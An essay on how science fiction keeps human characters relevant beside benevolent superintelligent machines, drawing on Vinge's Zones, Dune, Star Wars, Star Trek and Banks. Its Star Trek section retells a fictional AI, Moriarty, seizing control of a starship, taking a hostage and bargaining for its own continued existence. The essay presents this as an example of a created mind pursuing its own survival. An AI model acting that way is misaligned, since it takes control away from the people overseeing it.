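# Keeping humans relevant in fiction about benevolent superintelligence

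## Why a helpful superintelligence leaves human characters little to do

Many science fiction stories include machines that are both kind and much cleverer than people. If such a machine can and will solve any problem a human character faces, the character has nothing left to solve. This is difficult for writers because most plots consist of people trying to solve something. Writers have found a handful of ways around this, some ingenious and some barely explained. Philosophers and AI researchers face the same difficulty when they ask what people would do all day if advanced AI turned out well.

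A superintelligence is a mind far better than any human at every task that affects the outcome in question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defines it more broadly, as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The narrower definition is enough for a plot, because a machine that can identify the murderer spoils a murder mystery even if it writes bad poetry.

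A benevolent AI, which AI researchers call "aligned", wants what is good for people, which on many accounts includes their freedom to choose for themselves. Bostrom wrote of "philanthropic" values and argued that friendliness should be the machine's top goal. He thought a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease and poverty. He added that people could hand over many of their decisions as well as their work, since the machine would also be better at predicting the results of different policies. Handing over decisions is the harder problem for a novelist, because a hero can do without work more easily than without decisions.

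### Four conditions and a plague

The difficulty comes from four conditions, each attractive to a writer, that cannot all hold in one story:

1. The AI is far more capable than any person at whatever bears on the outcome.
2. It wants what is good for people.
3. It is present and free to act.
4. The main outcome turns on what a human character does.

Suppose a plague kills 1,000 people a day, and a doctor needs a month to find a cure that the AI can find in an hour. The first condition gives the AI this ability. By the second, it wants to use it right away, because it cares about the forty or so people who will die in that hour alone. By the third, nothing stops it from starting at once and distributing the cure. The doctor can still work all month, but whether she succeeds or fails changes nobody's chance of living, and the plague would end at the same time if she weren't in the story.

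If the AI stood aside out of respect for her, it would be letting about 30,000 people die so that she could make the discovery, which is hard to reconcile with the second condition. When little is at stake, as with a crossword, a considerate AI might well let a person work without help. But the excuse for holding back gets weaker as the stakes rise, and adventure plots depend on high stakes.

Bostrom points out that artificial minds are software, so once the first one exists, another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. If one copy of the AI is busy with an earthquake, a second can handle the plague. This mostly answers an objection an economist might raise, that the doctor still has a comparative advantage and so has useful work to do when the AI's time is scarce. A writer who wants the AI to be too busy has to explain why there is only one of it, and has then in effect removed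 it from the doctor's hospital.

The writer can give the doctor something to do again by changing one of the conditions. She is needed if the AI is weaker, perhaps good at reading scans but poor at chemistry, or if it lacks an ability that only people have. If its idea of care is to lock every citizen indoors for life, she has a worse threat than the plague to fight. She must find the cure herself if the AI is out of reach, whether because the laws of nature forbid such minds where she lives, a rule forbids it to intervene, it has left, or the outbreak is on a planet where it has no authority. If the writer drops the fourth condition, the AI can end the plague early in the novel, and the story can be about whether she goes back to her husband.

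### Choices that nobody else can make

Even without any of these changes, the argument does not apply when the outcome is itself a person's choice. If the cure needs a volunteer for its first trial, the AI may predict with near certainty that a particular patient will agree, but that prediction is not consent. However clever the AI is, it cannot consent for him, just as it cannot love someone for him.

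Forgiveness can also require a particular person. On a common view, only the victim of a wrong has the standing to forgive it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the question of who has that standing among the three that take up most of the philosophical discussion. If a doctor's carelessness started an outbreak, a widow may forgive her or refuse, and no machine can do it on the widow's behalf. Strictly speaking, the AI is then no longer better than people at every task, since it cannot perform this one at all, but the writer has not had to make it less intelligent. The choice can also be public, as when a peace depends on one ruler's agreement or a constitution depends on a vote.

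The exception works only if the AI's benevolence includes leaving people's choices alone. Bostrom lists fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop, and such a machine could presumably talk most people into most things. If the AI engineered a patient's consent, that consent would hardly be the patient's own.

Two decades later, Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what else might survive "post-instrumentality", his term for a situation in which people's efforts no longer serve any practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia* goes through his candidates from the least demanding to the most. People could appreciate art. They could climb Everest, and the option of having a machine carry them up would spoil the climb no more than helicopters do now. If climbers wanted to make a difference to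 somebody, another person could pledge to be sad unless they reached the summit, though the reviewer rightly finds this gimmicky. The strictest candidates are religious ritual and carrying out a dead grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her. Like consent and forgiveness, these acts are partly defined by who performs them, so a robot cannot fast on Yom Kippur for someone else.

### Why a life without trouble reads badly

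This is a problem for writers because, according to nearly all teachers of writing, readers don't enjoy stories about people with nothing to overcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also writes fiction, cites two of the blunter statements of this view in *Serious Stories* (2009): Orson Scott Card's "Stories are about people's pain" and Jack Bickham's rule that every scene must end in disaster.

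Yudkowsky recalls that when he was young, he assumed a superintelligence that went well would leave no stories to tell. He pictured the AI as a safe genie, so a character with a problem would just wish it away. Later he began to suspect that if he could not think of a single story he would want to read about that world, he might not want to live there either.

He does not stop at that conclusion, and with good reason, since most people go for years without an assassin shooting at them and their lives seem no emptier for it. The best story and the best life must therefore be judged by different standards. He guesses at two reasons why fiction needs the extra trouble. The first is that intense pain is far easier to produce than equally intense pleasure. The second is that readers are so far from the events that a writer has to exaggerate everything, and it may not be possible to exaggerate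 happiness enough. He also considers a milder view, that a story needs striving but not pain, and says this might be testable. Even if that view is right, it does not help the doctor much, because however hard she strives, she knows the cure is already in the pharmacy.

George Orwell had reached much the same conclusion in December 1943, in a Christmas essay for the left-wing weekly *Tribune* that he signed "John Freeman" and that Yudkowsky cites as *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*. He argued that people can describe happiness, and perhaps imagine it, only by contrast. He found the Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat. He was not convinced by the contented citizens of H. G. Wells and William Morris, or by the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, whom Swift meant his readers to admire. He also thought that writers had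 portrayed Hell well but failed with Heaven. Orwell compared the makers of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache.

Orwell still wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculous leg would be unthinkable, and he granted that everyone hopes to see the evils on Wells's list abolished. He advised aiming for human brotherhood without trying to describe the ideal society in detail.

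Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-run future, makes three complaints about utopias in the more recent *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*. They sound dull, because much of people's satisfaction, friendship and humour comes from challenge and conflict. They sound homogeneous, because any particular picture of daily life would suit only a few of the people living it. And they sound alien, because a world too far removed from the present always seems to be missing something. When he asked several hundred people to rate utopias, some from the literature and some he had written, none averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The best scorer was one of the vaguest, a world in which people may do whatever they like as long as they leave others alone. That vagueness is also a drawback, because it makes such a place hard to picture.

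A poll of this sort measures how readers react to a description, which can differ from how they would feel living the life described. Karnofsky himself thinks the problem lies in the descriptions. He thinks today's world could easily have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people a thousand years ago, though he believes it is probably much better than theirs.

Of the three complaints, only dullness has much to do with the four conditions. A superintelligence could presumably avoid the other two by arranging many different ways of life and keeping each as familiar as its inhabitants liked. But it makes dullness a worse problem than it was in Wells or Morris. If a plague broke out in Morris's England, the people there would have to deal with it, whereas a benevolent superintelligence would deal with any plague the writer introduced, so the characters would never have to.

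Gods cause the same problem in fiction. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky complains about C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help the great lion Aslan to defeat the White Witch. Aslan had mustered an army before the children arrived, and he defeats her himself, so Yudkowsky concludes that the story "has an extra lion". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good guessed that man would build "the deus ex machina in his own image". The term comes from the god whom Greek playwrights lowered onto the stage by crane to settle the plot. That god usually appeared only at the end, whereas a benevolent superintelligence is present from the start of the story.

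The Astral Codex Ten review offers slight evidence that the difficulty is real and not just something writing teachers habitually say. The reviewer thought *Deep Utopia* needed stories set in the world it describes, but finished the book unsure of how to write one. The one idea the reviewer liked without reservation, which Bostrom mentions almost in passing, was to have zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse really dies. By setting up such zones, the characters themselves change the third condition.

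### The writer's reasons and the world's

A reader who notices that the doctor's hospital has no AI can ask why in two senses. The novelist Peter Clines (2018) separates "the in-story reason" from "the author's reason". Fans call these Watsonian and Doylist, after Dr Watson, who narrates the Sherlock Holmes stories, and Arthur Conan Doyle, who wrote them. For example, *Early Sherlockian scholarship* (Donley, 2017) describes a 1902 open letter in which Frank Sidgwick criticised Watson for inconsistent dates in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. The author's reason for the inconsistency was that Conan Doyle had posted off chapters in a hurry without keeping copies. An in-story reason would have to involve Watson, such as a bad memory. TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, gives an example from *Star Trek*, whose aliens look human. The in-story reason is that an ancient race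 seeded the galaxy with its genes, and the author's reason is that rubber foreheads are cheap to make.

The in-story reason for the missing AI might be that a religious order outlawed thinking machines after a war, while the author's reason is that there would otherwise be no book. Some version of the author's reason applies in nearly every case, so pointing it out does not show that the in-story reason is bad. A critic should check whether the in-story reason is enough to keep this particular machine, with its particular motives, away from this plague, and whether the writer sticks to it in later chapters when it becomes inconvenient.

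People often confuse this difficulty with a separate one, how to write a mind cleverer than one's own. Scholars Online's *The Sherlock Holmes Law* states that a "fictional character can think no thought that the author cannot." The editor John W. Campbell rejected the young Vernor Vinge's story about a superhuman mind, telling him that nobody could write it.

Either difficulty can occur without the other. In the plague example, the AI never has to appear. A van can deliver the vaccine and the author need not know any immunology, but the doctor still has nothing to do. A hostile superintelligence is just as hard to portray as a kind one, yet its human enemies have plenty to do, whether or not they could plausibly win. Keeping such minds out of the setting avoids both difficulties, so a writer who does it may have been trying to avoid either one.

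## Vernor Vinge's Zones and other worlds without superintelligence

Vinge left a good record of his difficulty with portraying superhuman minds. The hero of "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), the first story he sold in the United States, is a chimpanzee whose mind a computer has enhanced. The website The Alexandrian describes this as sidling up to the superhuman mind, because Vinge limited the hero and the technology enough that he never had to portray one.

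Vinge wrote in a note, reprinted in GreaterWrong's *Vinge's Law*, that the important story would have been a sequel about the first human to get the same treatment, but he never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that one television comedy had used a senile superman to good effect.

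In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2025), James Wallace Harris calls Campbell's view silly. Campbell had already published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan* and many other stories about superhumans, and had published space travel stories decades before NASA existed. But the characters Harris finds easy to imagine are at the top of the human range or just past it, such as the janitor in *Flowers for Algernon* who becomes a genius after an operation. He grants that Arthur C. Clarke's transformed humans are almost impossible to imagine. Campbell seems to have been wrong about very clever people but closer to right about minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a dog's.

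### An opaque wall across the future

On a panel at an AI conference in 1982, Vinge called the creation of greater-than-human minds a "singularity", by analogy with a black hole, because he held that nobody living before it could know what the world would be like afterwards. He later illustrated the idea in an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, by saying that Mark Twain, if brought forward to the present, would understand it in a day or two, but that nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

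In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He suspected that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep to plausible science, had felt its effects first. They could once place unknowable beings millions of years in the future, but their most careful extrapolations now had such beings appearing soon, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even an empire of a few planets seemed likely to come only after the human era.

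In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge said that readers of hard science fiction can often see where an author has added something to keep the background intelligible. In these stories, superhuman minds haven't come along yet, or something forcibly holds them offstage or constrains them, "so you can still have a story about human-size characters". He mentioned two workarounds he had used or considered: a disaster big enough to knock technology back to a level he could describe, and "the gimmick" in his space operas, which he called the Zones.

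Vinge's phrase about human-size characters could refer to both difficulties, since readers have to be able to follow such characters and the characters need something to do. But nearly everything else he said on the subject is about the difficulty of describing superintelligence. He seems to have removed it mainly because he couldn't write about it, and to have given his heroes something to do as a by-product.

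### The Zones of Thought

In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics vary with distance from the centre of the galaxy. The farther out a mind or a computer is, the more it can do. Vinge divides the galaxy into four concentric regions:

| Zone | Where it lies | Minds it permits | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic core | Nothing as clever as a human | A crew that strays in becomes too stupid to fly out |
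| Slow Zone | The next layer out, including Earth | Human intelligence, but no true AI | Slower than light |
| Beyond | The outer galaxy | AI at the human level | Faster than light |
| Transcend | The outermost region | Superintelligences, which the characters call Powers | Faster than light |

Vinge told Lightspeed that superhuman intelligence is impossible in the Beyond, while SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes superhuman AIs as possible there. Either way, the godlike minds live in the Transcend, and a doctor in the Slow Zone has to find her own cure for a plague because any machine that could find it would lose that ability before it reached her. Of the four conditions, Vinge drops the one that requires the AI to be present and free to act.

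The Zones also explain why the Beyond still has ordinary people in it. According to The Alexandrian, civilisations at its upper edge are already on the brink of the Singularity and practically fall into it if they move any farther out. The civilisations still in the Beyond are those that have not yet gone. Vinge liked that the Zones let him put slower-than-light travel, starships and superintelligence in one novel. Without them, he would have had to show these as successive periods of history.

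Most of the plot consists of people crossing the borders between zones. Human researchers from the Beyond go up to an ancient archive at the lower edge of the Transcend and wake the Blight, a Power that absorbs whole civilisations. The characters call a malign Power like this a Perversion, according to Strange Horizons. One ship escapes downwards, carrying children in cold sleep and a device called Countermeasure that might destroy the Blight. It lands at the bottom of the Beyond, on a medieval planet whose doglike inhabitants, the Tines, are intelligent only in packs. A second ship sets out to rescue the children. Macmillan, the novel's publisher, notes that the pull of Vinge's universe is outwards and upwards, but the rescuers make a dangerous journey the other way. The descent makes their equipment work less well, but it also weakens whatever the Blight sends after them.

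At the climax, in *Chapter 41*, the border moves. The Blight's fleet is about 45 hours from the planet when a man named Pham Nuwen starts to guide Countermeasure, a device that draws so much power from the sun that the stars become the brightest light on the hillside. At first it seems to help the enemy. The lower border of the Beyond recedes, briefly putting the planet in something like the High Beyond, and the fleet speeds up until it is only minutes away. Then the border rushes outwards, far past its old position, and leaves both the planet and the fleet in the Slow Zone. The fleet is still 30 light-years away and can no longer travel faster than light. Its fastest slower-than-light ships have already been lost in battle, so the rest will need about 1,000 years to arrive. Vinge checked their speed in his working notes and got 3% of the speed of light.

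### How the Powers reach people anyway

The Zones keep superintelligence away from the Tines' planet, but Vinge still includes it elsewhere in the book. A Power called Old One takes an interest in the Blight. It cannot conveniently visit, so it builds Pham out of several bodies from a junkyard of wrecked ships and gives him the mind and memories of one of them. Alan Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, describes the librarian Ravna Bergsndot's date with Pham. She is disconcerted to discover that he is a kind of human computer terminal and that she can talk directly to Old One through him. When the Blight later kills Old One, the dying Power packs what it knows into Pham's head. The characters call this material "godshatter".

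Vinge invented Pham after deciding that his first draft, in which Ravna was a secret agent on the run, was too weak. He had decided this by the time he reached the fall of Relay, the communications hub where Ravna is a librarian in the later version. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge explained that Pham gave him "a direct witness" on the Slow Zone, the Depths and the nature of the Powers, as well as a romance he felt able to describe. Readers can learn about a Power from someone who has had one in his head, so Vinge never has to write from inside it for long.

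In a 1996 online discussion, *Zones of Thought (was Zindell's The Wild)*, a reader named Crosby took the moral to be that Powers can't do much at the human level without human help. The novel partly supports this. People carry out its crucial acts, but a superintelligence usually knows why they are doing them. At the end, Countermeasure causes only random turbulence along the border until Pham arrives, so the main outcome depends on a human character. But he guides it with knowledge that one superintelligence gave him, and something greater than the Powers designed the device. He comes to think of himself as "A tool made, and used, and now to be discarded." Even the human pilots who died destroying the Blight's fast ships were following advice from him that had sounded like nonsense.

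Old One's last act is to let Pham know that his memories are real and that he was once a man with a life of his own. This matters enormously to him but makes no difference to the war. In *The Net of a Million Lies* (Reactor, 2009), the novelist Jo Walton observes that humans are trivially unimportant in the larger scale of the book. She enjoys the contrast with the Tines, for whom two human children and a toy computer change everything.

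### Does the device hold up?

The Zones are a very strong in-story explanation for the limits on superintelligence, because a law of nature applies to every machine, whatever its motives, and no bribe or vote can change it. Vinge also keeps to this law when it is inconvenient. Countermeasure has to work at the bottom of the Beyond, where a superintelligence could not, so he made it a machine that completes its task "without ever a conscious thought".

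Vinge leaves the origin of the Zones open. *A Finite Future* (2011) points out that the characters of *A Fire Upon the Deep* suspect that superhuman beings partitioned the galaxy but can only guess why. The characters of the prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), have never been outside the Slow Zone and take it to be simply how the universe is. If the Zones are a law of nature, Vinge doesn't need to supply a motive for them. But if somebody built them, people in the Slow Zone owe their freedom of action to a mind far above the Powers. One of Vinge's working notes for the climax mentions the idea that the Zones must themselves be sentient.

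The weakest point is the ending, which comes close to a deus ex machina. In his notes, Vinge asked whether it was "still too unexplained" and thought that a direct explanation might make it seem less ad hoc. He also imagined a suspicious reader who, having seen him suddenly introduce a Power beyond the Powers, would expect him to bring Pham back to life too. So he cut a passage in which one of the children tries to save Pham in a coldsleep box, and put the body beyond retrieval. He wrote that a lot of readers get tired of stories in which death is "always ho-hum" because revival is possible. This is the plague problem again, applied to a single death. Because Powers can rebuild a man from wreckage, Vinge had to destroy Pham so thoroughly that even they couldn't restore him.

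Vinge himself called the Zones a gimmick in one interview and "a magical assumption" in another. Readers therefore have no reason to mistake them for a forecast, and can judge them by the stories they allow.

### Sleeping through the Singularity

Vinge's earlier novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) removes superintelligence without changing physics to forbid it. Its characters own devices that produce a "bobble", a sphere in which time stops and nothing outside can harm the occupants. They entered stasis for various reasons and emerged some time after 2250 to find Earth's cities in ruins and everybody gone. By the time of the main story, they have travelled some 50 million years into the future and have a murder to solve. A superintelligence would presumably have identified the killer at once, but none is left on Earth.

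Ramshackle Vampire's *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) sets out the explanation that Vinge seems to favour but never confirms: humanity became so intelligent that it lost interest in this plane of existence and left for another. The survivors who entered stasis last give some idea of how fast this happened. In the early twenty-third century one slightly superhuman group learned to distil antimatter from the sun, and only two years later a slightly cleverer group found such projects boring. Yudkowsky's *Re: Singularity* (1998) quotes Hal Finney, who noticed that the character who lived closest to the departure describes something like telepathy joining people into a group mind, so advanced AI may have had little to do with it.

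The method requires Vinge to explain only one absence, and he can leave even that a mystery. It is weaker than the Zones, though, because the explanation depends on the motives of the people who left. If they were kind, we might expect them to have left something for the travellers, such as a cure for old age or at least a message. Vinge can reply that minds like these have motives we can't follow. That is consistent with everything he wrote about the Singularity, but it would explain any other behaviour the plot required equally well.

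### A ban that lasts ten thousand years

Frank Herbert's *Dune*, which Campbell's magazine *Analog* serialised in the 1960s, keeps thinking machines out of its world by law. About 10,000 years before the story, people rose against computers and robots in a holy war, the Butlerian Jihad, and their scripture has since forbidden anyone to make a machine in the likeness of the human mind. People trained as Mentats do the calculating instead, and navigators who take a drug called spice guide starships for the Spacing Guild, which has a monopoly on interstellar travel.

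Vinge cited *Dune* in his 1993 essay but did not think a ban like the one in the novel could work. He argued that because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, forbidding such advances by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He had already written about such an attempt in *The Peace War* (1984), in which, according to The Alexandrian, a central authority suppresses technology in a last desperate effort to stay in power.

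The length of time makes his objection much stronger. Suppose the chance that somebody on some planet builds a forbidden machine and gets away with it is only 1 in 1,000 each year. The chance that the ban survives for 10,000 years is then 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. For the ban to have even odds of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 14,000. The temptation would sometimes be very great. If a plague were killing 1,000 people a day on a duke's planet, he and his doctor would have an excellent reason to break the law.

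A defender of Herbert could reply that no single police force has to uphold the ban, because the most powerful groups in the empire profit from it. A computer that could navigate would ruin the Guild, and the Guild can punish a planet by refusing to carry its goods. Religion also helps, since people who find thinking machines disgusting don't need watching. Herbert does let some people defect. The engineers of the planet Ix work at the edge of the law, and in the later novels they build a machine that can guide ships without the Guild. These answers make a long ban believable, though perhaps not one of ten thousand years, and they hold only if no defector ever builds a machine clever enough to protect itself.

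Readers often take Herbert's ban on thinking machines as a political lesson, and the novel supports that reading. Early on, a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, a politically influential order of women, tells the young hero that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but that this only let other people with machines enslave them. This is a serious argument about power, but it concerns human masters, and a kind machine that was free to act would not be under their control. The ban's long success in the story also isn't evidence that such a ban would work, since Herbert could make it last as long as he liked. Vinge's Zones don't risk misleading readers in this way, because nobody could adopt them as a policy.

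Removing the machines gives the characters plenty to do, but some of them have to do the machines' work, sometimes unwillingly. In *Dune*, Mentats serve as human computers. In *A Deepness in the Sky*, set where true AI is impossible, one of the two human factions enslaves people by inducing a condition like autism that turns them into compulsive workers. *A Fire Upon the Deep* does have superintelligences, and one of them uses Pham as a terminal.

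### The help that goes missing

After the border has moved and Pham has died, Ravna sees from her instruments that the planet is "out of reach of all help, out of reach of the Blight's fleet". The barrier that stops a hostile superintelligence also stops a friendly one, so no Power could cure a plague if one broke out among the Tines. The same surge dooms a million civilisations in the Beyond that relied on technology which no longer works, and Ravna thinks of the trillions who lived there in peace.

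*A Fire Upon the Deep* can make this trade look acceptable because the Blight is so terrible. Readers can't learn much from it about whether superintelligence would be good or bad on the whole, since whether superintelligence reaches the planet depends on where the border runs. They can learn even less from *Dune*, where the machines were destroyed before the story begins. In *Marooned in Realtime*, nobody can ask the vanished people whether they were happy, and an empty city would look much the same if they had all been murdered.

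In the 1993 essay, Vinge imagined a Singularity that went as well as anyone could wish, and asked what would become of people who chose to stay as they were. He wrote that the goal would be to treat them well, and added only a parenthetical remark: "perhaps even giving the stay-behinds the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". A novel about those people would have to deal with the problem that writers avoid by using the Zones, the bobbles and the Jihad.

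## Star Wars droids and the Enterprise computer, helpers with unexplained limits

Most science fiction on screen keeps a helpful machine in the cast rather than outlawing thinking machines or confining them to the edge of the galaxy. The writers make the machine less capable than its technology seems to allow, usually without explaining why. They therefore drop one of the four conditions, that the AI is far more capable than any person at whatever decides the outcome.

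The designer Chris Noessel listed more than 100 films and television shows featuring AI for his survey *Untold AI* (2018). He distinguished narrow AI, which works only in particular domains, from general AI, which thinks roughly as a person does, and super AI, which is far more intelligent than people. He classed C-3PO and BB-8 from *Star Wars* as general AI. He doubted that any film had shown a super AI, because human characters keep outthinking the AIs that might qualify. In *Evaluating strong AI interfaces in sci-fi*, he describes general AIs as computer versions of people and finds that they matter most to plots. This suits writers, because such a character can join a crew without making the other members redundant.

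### What nobody asks the droids to do

C-3PO is a translator who knows six million forms of communication. The novelist John Scalzi points out in *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI* that the droid can also improvise and lie. When stormtroopers find C-3PO and R2-D2 in a closet on the Death Star, the Empire's battle station, C-3PO lies about where his friends are and gets permission to leave by pretending that R2-D2 needs maintenance. R2-D2, a repair droid, searches the station's computer for a captive princess and stops a garbage compactor before it crushes the heroes.

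R2-D2 also carries the Death Star plans for much of the first film (1977), yet nobody on screen asks him what the station's weak point is. Nobody asks C-3PO how to win a war either, although a droid that can store six million languages could presumably store some military history too.

The film does give an in-story reason for one limit on machines. The rebels have to hit an exhaust port two metres wide. One pilot fires using a targeting computer and misses, but Luke Skywalker switches his off, trusts the Force and hits. The Force is an energy field that living things create, and droids apparently can't feel it. This explains why the rebels need Luke for the shot, but not why they need human generals.

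TARS, in *Interstellar* (2014), is a more capable helper, a former military robot on an expedition to find humanity a new planet. A scientist named Mann says the expedition needs people because machines improvise badly, since nobody can program a fear of death. But Mann is a coward who has faked his data to get himself rescued, and he soon turns out to be wrong about machines. When he tries to steal the main ship, he can't use the docking autopilot because TARS, which trusted him less than the crew did, has already disabled it. The pilot, Cooper, then performs a nearly impossible docking by hand and tells a second robot to take the controls if he blacks out. The film doesn't make clear why that robot isn't flying the ship in the first place.

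### One request to the Enterprise computer

The computer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–94) answers spoken questions, finds missing people and runs the holodeck, a room that can simulate any place or person. Captain Picard asks it for facts, then asks his officers for advice.

"Elementary, Dear Data", first shown in December 1988, begins with a small version of the plague problem. The engineer Geordi La Forge plays Dr Watson in a holodeck mystery, with the android officer Data as Sherlock Holmes. Data has memorised every Holmes story, so he recognises this one within moments and solves it. He means no harm, but he leaves La Forge with nothing to do. La Forge storms out, and later has to explain that playing through the story was part of the fun.

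The ship's doctor, Katherine Pulaski, says that Data could never solve a Holmes mystery he hadn't read. The computer's first attempt at a new one only recombines old plots, which Data recognises. La Forge then asks for an opponent "capable of defeating Data". According to the synopsis on the fan-written wiki Fandom, the bridge crew detect a power surge at that moment, but it passes quickly and nobody investigates.

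The computer has made a self-aware Professor Moriarty. He sees La Forge summon the arch that controls the holodeck and works out how to summon it too. He kidnaps Pulaski and hands Data a drawing of the *Enterprise*. The crew can't end the program, and Moriarty builds a device that makes the ship lurch. La Forge realises that he named Data when he should have named Holmes.

Picard goes in to talk because an attack might kill Pulaski. Moriarty, who has been serving her tea and scones, no longer cares about winning. He argues that he is alive because he thinks, and asks to go on existing. Picard tells him that no technology can yet take him out of the holodeck but promises that people will work on it, and Moriarty gives back control of the ship.

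A commenter on *Elementary, Dear Data*, Mission Log's podcast page about the episode, observes that La Forge had asked for someone who could defeat Data, not someone who could defeat Picard. Picard persuades Moriarty rather than defeating him, though, and the crew had no good plan if Moriarty had refused. The producer Maurice Hurley recalled a different ending, which was filmed before Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*, cut it. In that version Picard realised that Moriarty could leave the holodeck, because the drawing had done so, and lied to him about it. Roddenberry thought this made Picard look deceitful. Yet at the end of the sequel, "Ship in a Bottle" (1993), Picard similarly tricks Moriarty into believing he has left the holodeck when he is still inside a simulation.

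In *Who is Professor James Moriarty?*, on the official *Star Trek* site, Swapna Krishna writes that an ordinary holodeck character couldn't outthink Data, and that Moriarty can because he is conscious. But consciousness alone doesn't make anyone clever, since a mouse is presumably conscious. Moriarty also needed intelligence, and the ship's computer could evidently supply it without new hardware, after a one-sentence request from La Forge.

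Afterwards the characters discuss at length whether Moriarty is alive, but not what else the computer might be able to do. The critic Jo Lindsay Walton, in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, finds a similar preference in much more recent short stories, whose authors mostly still ask whether machines can feel, love or rebel, and ignore how today's AI works.

### Why the computer doesn't run the ship

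Later in the same season, in "Q Who", the *Enterprise* meets the Borg, a far more powerful enemy that kills 18 of the crew. Nobody asks the computer for a strategist capable of defeating the Borg, and Picard has to beg an almost omnipotent alien to rescue the ship.

One possible in-story explanation is that Starfleet has a rule against putting computers in command. It might have adopted one after the events of "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), an episode of the original series set about a century earlier, in which Starfleet lets a computer called M-5 command a starship during a war game and it kills hundreds of people. But Starfleet trusts at least one machine with command, since Data is third in line on the *Enterprise* and captains another ship in "Redemption" (1991). A rule against computers in command also wouldn't stop Picard from asking one for advice.

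The law provides a better reason not to create more minds like Moriarty. In "The Measure of a Man", which aired about two months after his first appearance, a judge rules that Data is not Starfleet's property, after Picard argues that building thousands of Datas to serve Starfleet would create a race of slaves. The same argument would apply to a crew that ordered a new conscious mind for every emergency. This might make a decent captain hesitate, but it doesn't explain why nobody raises the idea when a thousand people may die. Any such scruple is also gone by *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995), in which a starship has a holographic doctor.

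Perhaps the computer lacks initiative. That would explain why it doesn't tell the crew when somebody vanishes, a question fans raise on TV Tropes. In "Q Who", for example, two officers have to work out for themselves that Picard is gone. But a crew can get around a lack of initiative by asking, as La Forge did by accident. The ship's systems also show initiative in "Emergence" (1994), when they form a mind of their own, which saves everyone from an explosion the crew hadn't foreseen but is gone by the end of the episode.

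A shortage of power or memory is the weakest explanation for the computer's limits. The power surge was too brief for anyone to investigate, and in the sequel a small memory device can keep Moriarty's simulated universe running for the rest of his life.

The best explanation, though nobody on the ship gives it, is that the crew can have the computer create a very clever mind but don't know how to choose what that mind will want. La Forge asked for an able opponent and got Moriarty, who cared more about his own survival than about the game. Picard recovered the ship only because Moriarty turned out to be reasonable. A prudent captain would forbid such requests after that, and a line in which Picard did so would have explained the limit for the rest of the series.

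### Four kinds of ceiling

These machines have four kinds of limits: a lack of initiative, a narrow skill, a single body in one place, and comic or social incompetence. Many have more than one.

If a machine has no initiative, people have to notice that something is wrong and ask the right question. That takes some skill, as La Forge learned by asking the wrong one. This limit suits mysteries, where finding the right question is often most of the work of solving the case. It does little to keep the doctor in the plague example relevant, because she only has to tell the machine to find a cure.

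An AI with one narrow skill leaves the protagonist much more to do. If it could only translate, it would help her interview foreign patients, but she would still have to find the cure. The trouble with the Star Wars droids is that they have general minds despite their narrow jobs. A droid who can invent a story to fool stormtroopers could surely learn other things, and the films never explain why he doesn't.

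Enemies can capture or damage a machine that has only one body, or the machine may be in the wrong room. During the attack on the Death Star, enemy fire disables R2-D2 and Luke has to go on without him. Having a single body is a natural limit for a person but an odd one for software, which, as Bostrom pointed out, costs almost nothing to copy. In *The Rise of Skywalker* (2019), R2-D2 restores C-3PO's lost memory from a backup, which shows that copying works on droids. The rebels could apparently have had a C-3PO on every ship.

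People can ignore a comic or socially inept machine even when it is right. In *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980), C-3PO tells the pilot Han Solo that the odds against getting through an asteroid field are about 3,720 to 1. Solo tells him never to quote the odds, and gets through. If the figure was correct, Solo was reckless and extraordinarily lucky, and C-3PO looks foolish only because the script lets Solo live. Socially inept machines also leave leadership and persuasion to people. The doctor could have a good story of this kind if the AI found the cure in an hour but alarmed people so badly that nobody would take it.

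### The captain and the flea

Iain M. Banks, whose Culture novels feature starships with superintelligent minds, thought it absurd for a human captain to command such a ship. In an interview, *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011), he recalled that in the 1970s it had seemed clear to him that strong AI would exist by the time anyone achieved true interstellar travel, so a starship would be far cleverer than its crew. A captain giving it orders would be "as comical as a human being bossed about by a flea". His human characters leave such work to the machines, which do everything better "except be human (and, arguably, have fun)".

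Banks's argument about timing looks strong, since AI has advanced a great deal while nobody has come close to building a starship. His flea comparison is less convincing, because the cleverer party often defers to the less clever one. A civil servant may carry out the policy of a minister she considers a fool because she accepts the minister's authority, and a dog's owner may get up at six in the morning because he cares about the dog. A benevolent ship might let its captain choose the destination for either reason.

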